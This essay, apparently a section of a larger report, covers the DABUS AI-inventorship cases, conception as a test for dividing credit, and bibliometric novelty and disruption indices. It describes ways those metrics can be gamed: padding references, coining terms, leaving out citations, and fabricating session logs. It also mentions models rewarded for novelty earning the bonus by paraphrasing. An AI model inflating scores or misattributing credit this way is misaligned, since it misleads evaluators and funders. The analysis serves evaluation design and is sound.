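The European Patent Office's *J 0009/20* (2021), one of two almost identical appeal decisions, held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The board added that the case was not about whether the invention was patentable or whether an AI system can invent without human direction. The office checks the inventor's designation before it examines the invention, and the two checks are independent.

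South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in July 2021, and the University of Surrey's *World's first patent awarded for an invention made by an AI* (2021) called the decision a landmark. But the South African office checks only that an application is formally in order, and IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) describes the grant's significance as overblown. Days after the grant, a single Australian judge ruled that an AI system could be an inventor. The full court reversed that ruling in April 2022, and Australia's highest court declined to hear an appeal. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected Thaler's case in January 2025, holding that Japanese law grants patents only for inventions made by people. Thaler cannot appeal further in Japan.

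### When Thaler named himself

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler filed a new form in a related UK application, this time naming himself the inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court held that the statement made his claim to be the inventor "obviously defective".

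He tried the same thing in Europe, and the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026) rejected it in February as contradictory. Shortly before the hearing, he had offered a form naming only himself. The appeal board refused to consider it because he could have filed it much earlier and had twice turned down an invitation to file a new request. Just Patent Law (2026) reports that he has already filed another application.

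Germany and Switzerland accepted Thaler as the inventor. The German Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that a person qualifies as an inventor if their contribution significantly influenced the overall success, whatever its type or intensity. The court allowed Thaler to describe himself as the person who had caused DABUS to generate the invention. But it rejected a version that named him and added that DABUS had created the invention.

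The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in Thaler's favour in June 2025. It found that he had at least helped to provide data and train DABUS, had accepted the finished solutions and had recognised that they were a patentable invention. This is hard to reconcile with his statements elsewhere that the machine, not a person, had recognised what was new. An evaluator would want to know who or what picked out these two outputs and how many DABUS produced in total, a number that none of these rulings gives.

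### Whether the container was new and nonobvious

A few offices examined the inventions themselves. The Artificial Inventor Project, which is on Thaler's side, says the UK office found both to be new, nonobvious and useful in a preliminary examination, before Thaler named DABUS as the inventor. The UK courts didn't test that account.

The European Patent Office (2024) was less favourable. In a preliminary opinion, its examiners objected that the fractal shape had no technical effect compared with a container in an earlier patent application, so it involved no inventive step. They also objected that the application never explained what a "fractal profile" was. The application said that the wall would not be purely fractal and that practical considerations would dictate its form, which left a reader unsure what to make. Thaler asked for a decision on these objections, but the examiners declined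 because he had not validly named an inventor.

The Indian Patent Office (2026) refused the container application on 15 April on two independent grounds, according to Intepat's *AI Inventor in India*: a machine can't be an inventor, and the container was obvious. The office started from a German patent on a cylindrical container with curved surfaces that fit against each other. It combined this with two other documents, one describing flanges, collars and threads, and the other describing projections on a resin lining. Thaler replied that none of the three disclosed a fractal wall of uniform thickness. The office answered that he had shown neither a reason for skilled people to avoid the combination nor any data on an unexpected benefit.

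The Indian order's reasoning is rather thin, because it concludes that a skilled person "would have been able to arrive at" the container without showing that they would have done so. Still, the Indian and European examiners started from different documents and both doubted that the fractal shape achieved anything.

| Jurisdiction | Latest result on the inventor | Verdict on the container's novelty and obviousness |
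|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | None |
| United Kingdom | Refused | Favourable in a preliminary examination, according to Thaler's project |
| European Patent Office | Refused | Preliminary objection that it was obvious, never decided |
| Germany | Thaler accepted | Application returned to the patent office for examination |
| Switzerland | Thaler accepted | None from the court |
| Australia | Refused | None |
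| South Africa | DABUS accepted | None |
| Japan | Refused | None |
| India | Refused | Obvious |

So the refusals and the South African patent are poor evidence about whether AI can produce something new. The only final verdict on the merits is that the most litigated AI invention in the world, a container, was obvious.

### Conception

Under US law, an inventor is someone who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Conception is complete when someone of ordinary skill could build the invention from that idea without extensive research or experiment. Wanting a solution or having a general plan for finding one isn't enough. A technician who builds the device from the inventor's description hasn't conceived it.

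When several people work together, each has to contribute to the conception, but nobody has to supply all of it. The Federal Circuit set out a test for joint inventors in *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about an artificial lens for the eye. Each joint inventor must:

1. contribute in some significant way to conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice, which means making it work;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
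3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

In guidance issued in February 2024, the US patent office applied the Pannu factors to people who use AI. Using an AI system didn't disqualify someone from being an inventor if they had contributed significantly to the claimed invention, and each claim needed at least one such person. Merely owning the system, overseeing it or giving it a problem wasn't enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be.

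The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. It reasoned that the Pannu factors divide credit among people, so they can't apply between a person and a machine that can't legally be an inventor. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or software. If one person works with an AI system, examiners ask only whether that person conceived the invention, as they would for any other invention. The Pannu factors still apply if two or more people are involved.

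### A beekeeper, a model and a vent

Suppose a beekeeper notices that her colonies swarm earlier after warm nights. She asks a model to design something that cools a hive without electricity. The model proposes a vent whose lid rests on a strip of two metals. The strip bends as it warms and lifts the lid. She builds the vent exactly as described, and it works.

Under the 2024 guidance, she would probably not be an inventor, because she stated the problem and built the vent but the model supplied the whole design. The model couldn't be an inventor either, so nobody could patent the vent.

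The 2025 guidance is harder to apply. On a strict reading, the beekeeper still isn't the inventor, because she had no definite idea of the vent until the model described it. But the guidance also treats the model as only an instrument, and an astronomer who finds a comet with a telescope doesn't share the credit with it. On that reading, she conceived the vent when she read and understood the answer, since no other person had the idea before her. The comparison seems weak to me as a matter of credit, because the model's answer contained the invention itself, whereas a telescope shows where the comet is.

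Now suppose the bees seal the vent with resin, and she redesigns the lid so that its movement scrapes the resin off. Under the 2024 guidance, this is probably a significant contribution, so she could patent the vent with the scraper. Under the 2025 guidance, she must instead have conceived the complete invention, including the part that came from the model. Read strictly, the newer guidance requires more of a lone inventor than the one it replaced, even though calling AI a tool sounds more generous.

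A German court might accept the beekeeper as the inventor of both versions, because her request and her work on the hives influenced the result. She did the same things in every case, but the verdict changes because the inventor under US law is the person who formed the idea, while under German law it can be a person who helped bring it about.

### Dividing credit with dated records

Evaluators of automated research can borrow the idea of conception without the rule that only people count. They could divide the result into its main ideas, then find the earliest dated record that states each one completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The beekeeper's records might look like this:

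| Date | Record | Idea | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Her notebook | Colonies swarm earlier after warm nights | Beekeeper |
| 9 May | Her prompt | A hive needs cooling without electricity | Beekeeper, for the problem |
| 9 May | The model's answer | A vent that a metal strip opens | Model |
| 23 May | Her sketch | A lid that scrapes off resin | Beekeeper |

This is more informative than a patent, which would list one name or none. For the Riemann proof, the original messages would be better evidence than the timeline Claude compiled.

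US courts have long experience with such records. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so rivals often had to prove when they had conceived it. Courts require corroboration of an inventor's word, such as a notebook page that a colleague signed and dated at the time. A research group could get similar corroboration by having its AI provider keep the logs, or by depositing them with someone outside the group each week.

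The earliest record of an idea shows who brought it into the project, but someone would still have to search for prior art to find out whether it was new. Gardeners already use heat-driven openers on greenhouse windows, and the model may have learned about the vent from a description of one.

Selection also counts for too little under the conception test. If the model had offered forty designs and the beekeeper had seen that only this one would work, US law might treat her as merely recognizing an idea that wasn't hers. Evaluators should also record how many options the model gave and who chose among them.

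### Why the human share looks larger than it is

Thaler lost in Britain because he disclosed the AI's role. A UK Supreme Court judge asked what would have happened if the application had simply named Thaler as the inventor. The patent office's lawyer replied that there would have been no objection, because the office doesn't ask "well, was it really him?" The High Court agreed in 2025 that an applicant who kept quiet about the AI would have faced no objection. Under its rules, the European Patent Office also does not verify whether the named inventor is the right one, and US examiners normally presume that the named inventors are correct.

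This gives applicants a strong reason to exaggerate what people contributed. Suppose a patent would be worth $10 million, an AI system supplied the whole idea, and a rival would have a 5% chance of proving it. An applicant who tells the truth gets nothing, while one who names an employee as the inventor can expect about $9.5 million, before allowing for penalties. The Artificial Inventor Project notes that misrepresenting the inventor can be a crime in the United States and Canada, but applicants are punished only if someone finds out.

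A competitor in a lawsuit is the most likely to find out who had the idea, and may be able to obtain the prompts and question the supposed inventor under oath. A buyer might also investigate. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that uncertainty over who contributed what is a distinct risk and should lower the price of AI-assisted patents. That discount would reward owners who keep good records, but it would have little effect on patents that nobody sells or challenges.

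An owner could also create misleading records. After getting the idea for the vent from one model, the beekeeper could open a new session, describe the vent as her own idea and ask for help with the drawings. The second log would be genuine and properly dated, but it would make it look as if she had supplied the invention. An evaluator should therefore ask for every session on the subject, including those on other accounts, although nobody can be sure of getting them all.

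AI developers have the opposite incentive, because a discovery that a machine made alone is better advertising than one that needed an expert. Thaler also had a reason to play down his own part, because he wanted a test case about machine inventors. Patents will therefore tend to overstate the human contribution, while company announcements will tend to overstate the machine's. A count of patents that name a machine as inventor would find almost none, even if AI had made many inventions.

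The High Court judge suggested that a requirement to identify AI-generated inventions might be worth considering, but left the matter to others. Such a rule would do little good while applicants could lose the patent by answering honestly. Journals don't need a human inventor, so they can require authors to say who or what supplied each main idea and promise that the answer won't affect whether the paper is accepted.

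## Measuring novelty by unusual combinations of sources and terms

The legal tests need someone to read each invention closely, which is too slow for comparing thousands of papers. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, instead estimate novelty with novelty indicators, which are numbers computed from a paper's references, words or meaning. Most of these give a high score to a paper that combines things other papers rarely combine. Bibliometricians therefore treat unusual recombination as a sign of novelty, unlike the sceptic who says that AI systems only recombine and treats recombination as the opposite of novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, cite Schumpeter, Weitzman and Arthur in support of the bibliometricians' view, though they add that not all breakthroughs come from new combinations.

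### Rare pairs of journals

The best-known indicator comes from Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, who analysed 17.9 million papers. They used journals to stand for areas of knowledge, and measured how unusual it was for a paper to cite two particular journals together:

1. List every pair of references in a paper. A paper with 11 references has 55 pairs.
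2. Replace each reference with the journal that published it, and count how often each pair of journals occurs across all the papers of that year.
3. Shuffle the citations between papers at random, keeping the number that each paper gives and receives, and count again. Ten shuffles give an average count, which is what chance would produce, and a standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies.
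4. Compare the real count with the shuffled ones:

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation

Suppose references to a beekeeping journal and a journal of medical statistics occur together 4 times in a year. If the shuffles give an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, then z = (4 − 20)/5 = −3.2. A negative score means that the pair occurs less often than expected by chance.

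The shuffling matters because famous journals often appear together by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* appeared with *Experientia* 454 times, and the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* appeared with *Life Sciences* 469 times. Chance would have produced about 256 of the first pair and 3,147 of the second, so the first pair is conventional and the second is unusual.

Each paper has a list of z-scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was and the 10th percentile, the score that marks off the lowest tenth of its pairs, to measure how novel it was. They then looked for "hits", papers in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. Among papers from the 1990s that were more conventional than most but had a 10th percentile below zero, 9.1% were hits. The rate was 5.8% for papers that were only conventional, 5.3% for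 papers that were only novel, and 2.1% for papers that were neither. Only 6.7% of papers were both conventional and novel.

The beehive study might belong there, since most of its references would be to ordinary bee research and a few to medical statistics. But the finding is about influence and doesn't show that a low z-score means a paper is new.

The z-score also mixes how rare a pair is with how much data there is about it. If two larger journals occur together 400 times when chance would give 2,000, with a standard deviation of 50, the pair is again at a fifth of its expected count, but z is −32 instead of −3.2. A later version by Lee, Walsh and Wang avoids this by dividing the observed count by the expected one, which gives 0.2 in both cases. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* that a paper's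 score is the negative logarithm of the 10th percentile of these ratios, so a 10th percentile of 0.2 gives a score of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6.

### New pairs, new words and distance

Wang and colleagues count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper in their database had cited together. Each new pair adds between 0 and 1 to a paper's score, and adds more if the two journals have rarely been cited alongside the same third journals. To exclude trivial pairs, they ignore the least-cited half of all journals and require each new pair to occur again within three years. Of the papers published in 2001, 89% scored zero.

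Journals are a coarse measure, because one journal may publish work on many subjects. *Measuring novelty in science with word embedding* (Shibayama, Yin and Matsumoto, 2021) compares the cited works themselves. It turns the words of each reference's title into embeddings and gives a high score to a paper whose references are far apart in meaning.

In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025) ignore references and search the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers for the first appearance of words such as "positron", phrases, and pairs of words such as "carbon" and "nanotube". About 7% of papers introduced a new word, 25% a new phrase and 61% a new pair of words. A term counts only if it appears more than once in the collection, so a newly coined word doesn't count until someone repeats it.

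In *Identify novel elements of knowledge with word embedding* (2023), Yin and colleagues object that most indicators measure new combinations and neglect new elements. Their indicator uses embeddings to measure how far a paper is from the most similar earlier paper.

Indicators based on references also assume that a reference list shows where an idea came from. Bornmann and colleagues describe interviews with researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics. These researchers traced their ideas to practical problems and conversations with colleagues, and had used references mainly to give context. Arts and colleagues cite a survey of 9,000 academics in which more than half of the cited papers had at most a minor influence. The link between references and the origin of ideas is probably weaker still in automated research. The AI Scientist searches for work to cite after its experiments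 are over, so its reference list partly reflects that search.

Novelty measures based on a paper's references can miss a major discovery. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023), in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, scored the 1948 transistor paper, which led to a Nobel Prize. Its references contained no new journal pairs, and its 10th-percentile z-score was about 8, so it looked entirely conventional. But it introduced the word "transistor", which more than 100,000 later papers have used.

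### Comparing the scores with authors and prizes

Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the broadest check of these indicators in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*. They asked scientists about one of their own papers and received 2,226 replies, a response rate of 9.3%. Respondents said whether the paper had created, discovered or explained something not previously reported, and it counted as novel if they said yes to any of the three. They also said whether the paper's information was unique or easy to replace, and whether there had been any active debate on its topic.

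The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a paper with a 50% chance of being novel has odds of 1. An odds ratio of 1.33 per standard deviation means that the odds are multiplied by 1.33 when the indicator rises by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average paper and one that scores higher than 84% of papers. In the example, this raises the chance of being novel from 50% to 57%. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the indicator gave no information about novelty.

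| Indicator | Novel, according to its author | Hard to replace, according to its author | No earlier debate on the topic | Paper by a Nobel laureate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare journal pairs (ratio version) | 1.17 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 1.39 |
| New phrases | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 2.52 |
| New pairs of phrases | 1.13 | 1.37 | 1.02 | 5.60 |
| Distance from earlier papers | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

Nearly all of these indicators were related to what the authors said about novelty and uniqueness, but only weakly. Only distance from earlier papers was clearly related to the lack of a debate. The original z-score had an odds ratio of 1.06 for novelty, which could be due to chance, so dividing by the expected count seems to be an improvement. The indicators were poor at identifying papers that contradicted the mainstream view, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for discoveries as radical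 as relativity.

Even the best figure for novelty, 1.33, is too low for judging a single paper. Given one paper that its author called novel and one that its author didn't, picking the one with the higher score would be right about 58% of the time, by a rough calculation that assumes the scores follow bell curves.

Some indicators worked in most of the seven fields that Shibayama and colleagues compared, and others worked in only a few. The fields ranged from medicine to physics but did not include mathematics or computer science, where AI systems have produced much of their research so far.

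Authors may overrate their own papers or not know about earlier work, and the nine in ten who didn't reply might have answered differently. Mistaken labels could also make a good indicator look bad. If authors mislabel many papers at random, even a perfect measure of novelty will agree with them only some of the time.

Bornmann and colleagues instead used outside experts, scientists who had recommended biomedical papers on the website F1000Prime and tagged them with labels such as "new finding". A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio version of the journal-pair score was associated with 7.5% more "new finding" tags. The score based on first-time pairs mostly did not match the experts' tags. These experts had no stake in the papers, but they tagged only work they thought worth recommending, so the comparison leaves out most ordinary papers.

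For the last column of the table, Shibayama and colleagues compared 684 papers by Nobel laureates with papers from the same journal, year and field. Most of the odds ratios are higher, and the distance between references, which isn't in the table, scored 2.23. But prize committees reward importance as well as novelty, and they choose after seeing what became of the work. This favours indicators based on new terms, since a term that nobody took up doesn't count. The comparison papers may also be novel. Arts and colleagues mention one from 2000 that introduced the phrase "midinfrared quantum cascade laser" but didn't win a prize.

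Nobel comparisons also give inconsistent results. Using 584 prize papers, Arts and colleagues (2025) found that new phrases identified prize papers best, and that neither the z-score nor the score for first-time journal pairs distinguished them from the comparison papers. In the 2023 version of their work, which used 501 prize papers and slightly different matching, the z-score did. Semantic distance from earlier papers failed in both versions, though Yin and colleagues' measure of it succeeded in the 2026 comparison. An indicator's success in a Nobel test may therefore depend on how researchers built the sample.

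Shibayama and colleagues recommend using several indicators together and applying them to groups of papers. Errors average out across a group. With an odds ratio of 1.33, it would take about 100 novel papers and 100 others for the gap between their average scores to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A funder could therefore learn something from the average score of all 166 FARS papers, but very little from any single paper's score.

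*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) also uses averages to estimate the impact of AI-generated ideas, based on the citations of the most similar existing papers. Its average estimate for AI ideas was 21% lower than for human papers that followed up the same starting papers. The estimate is crude, because the citations of similar papers only weakly predict a paper's own citations (rank correlation 0.155, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

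### Padding the references

Averaging removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the owner of a system has raised every score on purpose. The z-score is especially easy to raise. Suppose an automated paper has 30 references to closely related journals, which form 435 conventional pairs. The owner adds two references to journals in remote fields, such as glaciology and medieval law. This creates 61 new pairs, for a total of 496. The new pairs make up 12% of the total, so if all 61 are rarer than chance, the 10th percentile falls below zero and the paper counts as novel.

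The median hardly changes, so a conventional paper would move into the group with the highest hit rate. One added reference would not have been enough, because its 30 pairs would make up only 6.5% of the total. Moving a paper this way generally takes about one remote reference for every nineteen ordinary ones.

When novelty is measured by first-time journal pairs, a single reference can give a paper a high score. Wang and colleagues illustrate their indicator with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on imaging brain tissue. Of its 171 journal pairs, nine were new, and all nine involved one article from *Nature Materials*. Those nine pairs gave the paper a score of 8.99 and put it in the top 1% of its field. The score was deserved, because the paper effectively combined an electron microscope with a device for cutting thin slices in a new way, and it helped make detailed maps of the brain possible.

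But a paper that cited the *Nature Materials* article for no reason would get the same nine pairs. The rule that a pair must occur again within three years helps somewhat, since most pointless pairs will never recur. An owner who publishes 166 papers can still satisfy it by putting the same odd pair in two of them, if the database covers both.

A judge could recompute the score with each reference removed in turn to see which references it depends on. But Denk and Horstmann's score would fall to zero just as a padded one would, so someone would still have to read the paper and decide whether it uses the source. A reader of the beehive study would need the statistics references to tell where the method came from, but would miss nothing if the article on glaciers were removed.

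### Coining terms and joining remote topics

An owner can raise the score for new words by renaming something familiar. If two papers call the effect of warm nights on swarming "thermoswarmism", the first has introduced a new word that passes the repetition rule. Unlike "transistor", the word names something beekeepers could already describe.

New pairs of words are even easier to produce. The average title and abstract contain 816 pairs, about as many as 41 different words would form. Adding one out-of-place word to those 41 creates up to 41 pairs that no paper has used before, whereas the median paper introduces two. The owner again needs a second paper to repeat them. Arts and colleagues adjust for text length in their analyses, but this wouldn't help much, because one word barely lengthens the abstract.

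Vocabulary can also change without anyone trying to game a score. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) found that hundreds of words, mostly verbs and adjectives of style rather than nouns for new subjects, became much more common after ChatGPT's release. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that language models helped write 89% of the papers entering a large biomedical archive at the end of 2025. The individual words are old, but pairs such as "showcasing" and "swarming" may be new, so the number of new pairs could rise while the number of new ideas stays the same.

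Distance from earlier papers is harder to raise by rewording, because embeddings depend more on meaning than on wording. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, found that Yin and colleagues' indicator nearly always detected a copy of a whole paper but was much less reliable when the copied claims came from several papers. The owner can also raise the distance by choosing a stranger topic. A study of swarming and medieval court records would be far from every earlier paper, but nonsense would be too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) rates how dissimilar an idea is from earlier work separately from how nonobvious it is, since an idea can be unlike anything in the literature and still be obvious.

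None of these tricks costs much. *Novelpy* (2022) is a free software package that computes many of the indicators, so an owner with the right data could test hundreds of reference lists before submitting a paper. A language model could suggest the remote references and the coined terms for a few cents. By comparison, an average FARS paper cost $1,120 whether or not it contained anything new, and the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000.

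Developers also have a reason to raise such scores, because they already use them to compare their systems. *SciDER* (2026), for example, reports that its research system beat a rival by 13% on a novelty score based on distance from the existing literature. The higher score may reflect better ideas, but it could also result from ideas that are merely stranger.

### What happens when models train for novelty

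The experiments closest to this kind of gaming reward a language model for novelty during training. *ExTra* (2026) gave a model credit for correct solutions and extra credit for unusual ones. A moderate bonus improved the model's results, but a bonus five times as large made them substantially worse.

The experiment also compared ways of measuring novelty. One version rewarded new short sequences of text, and another rewarded distance between embeddings. The embedding version did better by only 1 percentage point when the model had one attempt at each problem, but by 5 points when it had 16 attempts and needed just one to succeed. Sixteen attempts help only if they differ in substance, so the model rewarded for new text probably earned some of its bonus by paraphrasing the same solution.

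*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) also found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the training reward made a model worse. Giving the bonus to separate "explorer" models instead raised the average score on five sets of mathematics problems from 45.6% to 48.9%. Ordinary training for four times as many steps reached 47.3%. With a different measure of novelty, based on the distance to the nearest earlier solutions, the explorer method reached 47.4%, just 0.1 percentage points above the longer training.

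In these experiments, a program could check whether each answer was correct. When *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* tested other novelty measures, it scored only correct solutions for novelty, which limits how much a model can gain from being merely strange. Most research papers have no answer key, but a funder using these indicators could approximate one by having reviewers reject unsound papers before anyone computes a novelty score. The funder could also keep the choice of indicator secret until the papers are in.

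## Measuring novelty by the disruption of later citations

An owner can raise a paper's scores on indicators based on references and words before submitting it, because those indicators depend only on what the paper contains. A disruption index depends mostly on what later researchers cite. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed the best-known version for patents in 2017, and Lingfei Wu and colleagues applied it to scientific papers in 2019. The index assumes that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later researchers will cite the paper without citing the work it built on.

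### Counting who cites what

The index sorts later papers into three groups:

- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Bibliometricians call a paper with a high score disruptive. They call one with a negative score consolidating, because later authors cite it together with the earlier work it cites. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports a score of 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. A 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project, with about as many citations, scores −0.017.

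Suppose the beehive study has only two references, a popular paper on survival analysis and an obscure one on swarming. Five years later, 6 papers cite only the study, 3 cite it along with one of its references, and 11 cite only the references. Now suppose the system had left the popular paper out of its reference list:

| Later papers that cite | With both references | Without the popular one |
|---|---|---|
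| Only the beehive study (F) | 6 | 8 |
| The study and a reference (B) | 3 | 1 |
| Only a reference (R) | 11 | 1 |
| Index | 3/20 = 0.15 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

Both columns describe the same study with the same readers, but leaving out one reference more than quadruples the score. The index therefore rewards uncredited copying. The AI-written documents that Gupta and Pruthi's experts traced to uncited sources would score higher for the omission, because the index leaves out citations to sources that a document doesn't list. An evaluator could correct for this by finding the closest earlier paper, adding it to the reference list and recalculating.

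### Long reference lists and large teams

The length of a paper's reference list also affects its disruption index when authors are honest, because a longer list gives later papers more chances to share a reference with it. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined 47 million papers and found that the average index fell steeply as lists grew to about 30 references, then levelled off near zero. When they shuffled the citations at random, about 85% of the fall remained, even though shuffling removes all information about which papers displaced which.

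This affects the best-known finding of Wu and colleagues' 2019 study, that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. Large teams cite more references. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the average index rose with team size. But this comparison may unfairly favor large teams. Ten references in a single author's paper may be everything the author cited, while ten in a large team's paper may be what remains of thirty. The deletions hide some of the work the team built on, much as leaving out the survival analysis paper did.

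Whether small teams' papers appear more disruptive depends on how researchers analyze the citations. Alexander Petersen and colleagues counted citations for five years and found that disruption rose slightly with team size after they adjusted for the numbers of references and citations. Lin and colleagues report that small teams' papers are again more disruptive when citations are counted for more than ten years, perhaps because small teams' work takes longer to attract attention.

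Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, examined this dispute by running many plausible combinations of definitions and statistical models instead of choosing one. Larger teams had robustly lower disruption scores, but the effect was so small that Leibel and Bornmann questioned its practical importance. If the choice of definition can reverse a result from tens of millions of papers, a developer could probably find a definition that makes its own system look disruptive. A funder should therefore fix the definition before anyone calculates a score.

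### Whether science has become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that disruption had fallen sharply since the mid-twentieth century. They analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the decline to bad records. A paper with no recorded references scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R are zero. The 2023 analysis included 972,161 papers with that score, but a bug in the plotting software dropped them from the published histograms. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them. Older papers were more likely to be recorded without references, so science could appear to become less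 disruptive as record-keeping improved. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

*Nature* published this critique on 12 August 2026, with the more cautious claim in its title that such errors "can partially drive" the decline, alongside a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. In a preprint of their response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), they object that a fifth of the critics' sample wasn't research. The sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* series, which have no references because books like that don't cite anything. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main database in the 2023 study, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

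Park and colleagues also applied the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, to the original data. Disruption still fell, by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, they put the disruption score of the average paper at 0.040 and that of the average Nobel-winning paper at 0.131.

So missing references probably explain some but not all of the original decline. The rest could still come from longer reference lists, because the model assumes that the effect of their length is linear, whereas Huang and Xie found that it is steep at first and then flat. Park and colleagues also report that a version of the index without R fell in the real citation network and stayed flat in a shuffled one. But Huang and Xie found that shuffling almost eliminates group B, and without B and R the index is F/F, which equals 1 in every year. The index should therefore stay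 flat in a shuffled network even if longer lists affect it in the real one.

The Economist concluded in August that the question "remains moot". It also reported that disruption may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to a reanalysis by Petersen and colleagues. Until someone settles this, an evaluator should compare AI-generated papers only with human papers from the same year and field.

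### What a high score means

Lin and colleagues argue that the index measures how far a paper displaces its most-cited reference. That reference receives on average 40% of all citations to the paper's references, so it largely determines R. The most-cited reference in Watson and Crick's paper was Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's proposal that DNA had three strands, which the double helix replaced.

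To show that the pattern is general, Lin and colleagues examined 49,077 highly cited and highly disruptive papers. Of these, 52% shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.4% if fields were assigned at random. But nearly all authors mostly cite their own field, so ordinary papers would have been a better comparison.

Their survey is better evidence. Twenty scholars named papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The disruptive papers had an average score of 0.21 and the consolidating ones −0.011. Given one paper of each kind, picking the higher-scoring one as the disruptive paper would be right 83% of the time. But the scholars presumably named clear and famous cases, which most papers are not.

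A typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper itself, which pushes the index close to zero whatever the paper contains. This is a serious problem for judging recombinations. If the beehive study cites a standard work on survival analysis that 50,000 later papers also cite, and 9 papers cite the study, its score can't be higher than about 9/50,000, or 0.0002. This limit would apply even if it were the best study of swarming ever written, because medical researchers would still cite the work on survival analysis without citing the study.

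In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether. They note that a paper with three citations can score (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which would be high even for a landmark. They also reanalysed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that the countries with the largest shares of papers scoring above zero were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the scores may reflect the citation habits of small or underfunded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones. Gaps in the database could also raise scores, as they did for old papers.

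Their objection is convincing when the index is used to rank countries or judge obscure papers. It is less convincing for well-known papers, where the survey suggests that the index contains some information, though not about novelty. In 1995 physicists produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that theorists had predicted decades earlier. The result was new and won a Nobel Prize, but bibliometricians use it as a standard example of a consolidating paper because it made the older theory more important. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may get a low score for the same reason, since mathematicians would probably cite it alongside older theorems that assumed the hypothesis.

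A discovery can also be disruptive without being especially novel. In *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) scored US patents separately for impact, novelty and disruption. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, the standard way of copying DNA, stood out for impact and disruption but less for novelty. The researchers found that a patent's weakest score was the best guide to whether it was paradigm-shifting, so a high disruption score can't make up for low novelty.

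### Simultaneous discoveries and other repairs

Suppose two teams make the same discovery independently, and 100 later papers cite both teams' papers but nothing earlier. Each team's paper scores 1. If the second team adds a citation to the first team's paper, all 100 later papers now cite both the second paper and one of its references. They move from F to B, and the second paper's score drops from 1 to −1.

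Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found that this happens in practice. All ten of the landmark papers on which the index and their own measure disagreed most involved simultaneous discoveries or one discovery split between two papers. The problem may become more common with automated research, because systems built on similar models may reach the same result within days of each other. It also gives a system's owner a reason not to acknowledge a rival.

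Kim and colleagues' measure gives each paper two embeddings, one for the work that led to it and one for the work that followed, and counts the paper as disruptive if the two are far apart. A computer learns the embeddings by following chains of citations through the whole network, so one added citation makes little difference. After adjusting for citation counts, they found that their measure helped to identify Nobel-winning papers and physics milestones, while the original index didn't. However, nobody can check a score by hand.

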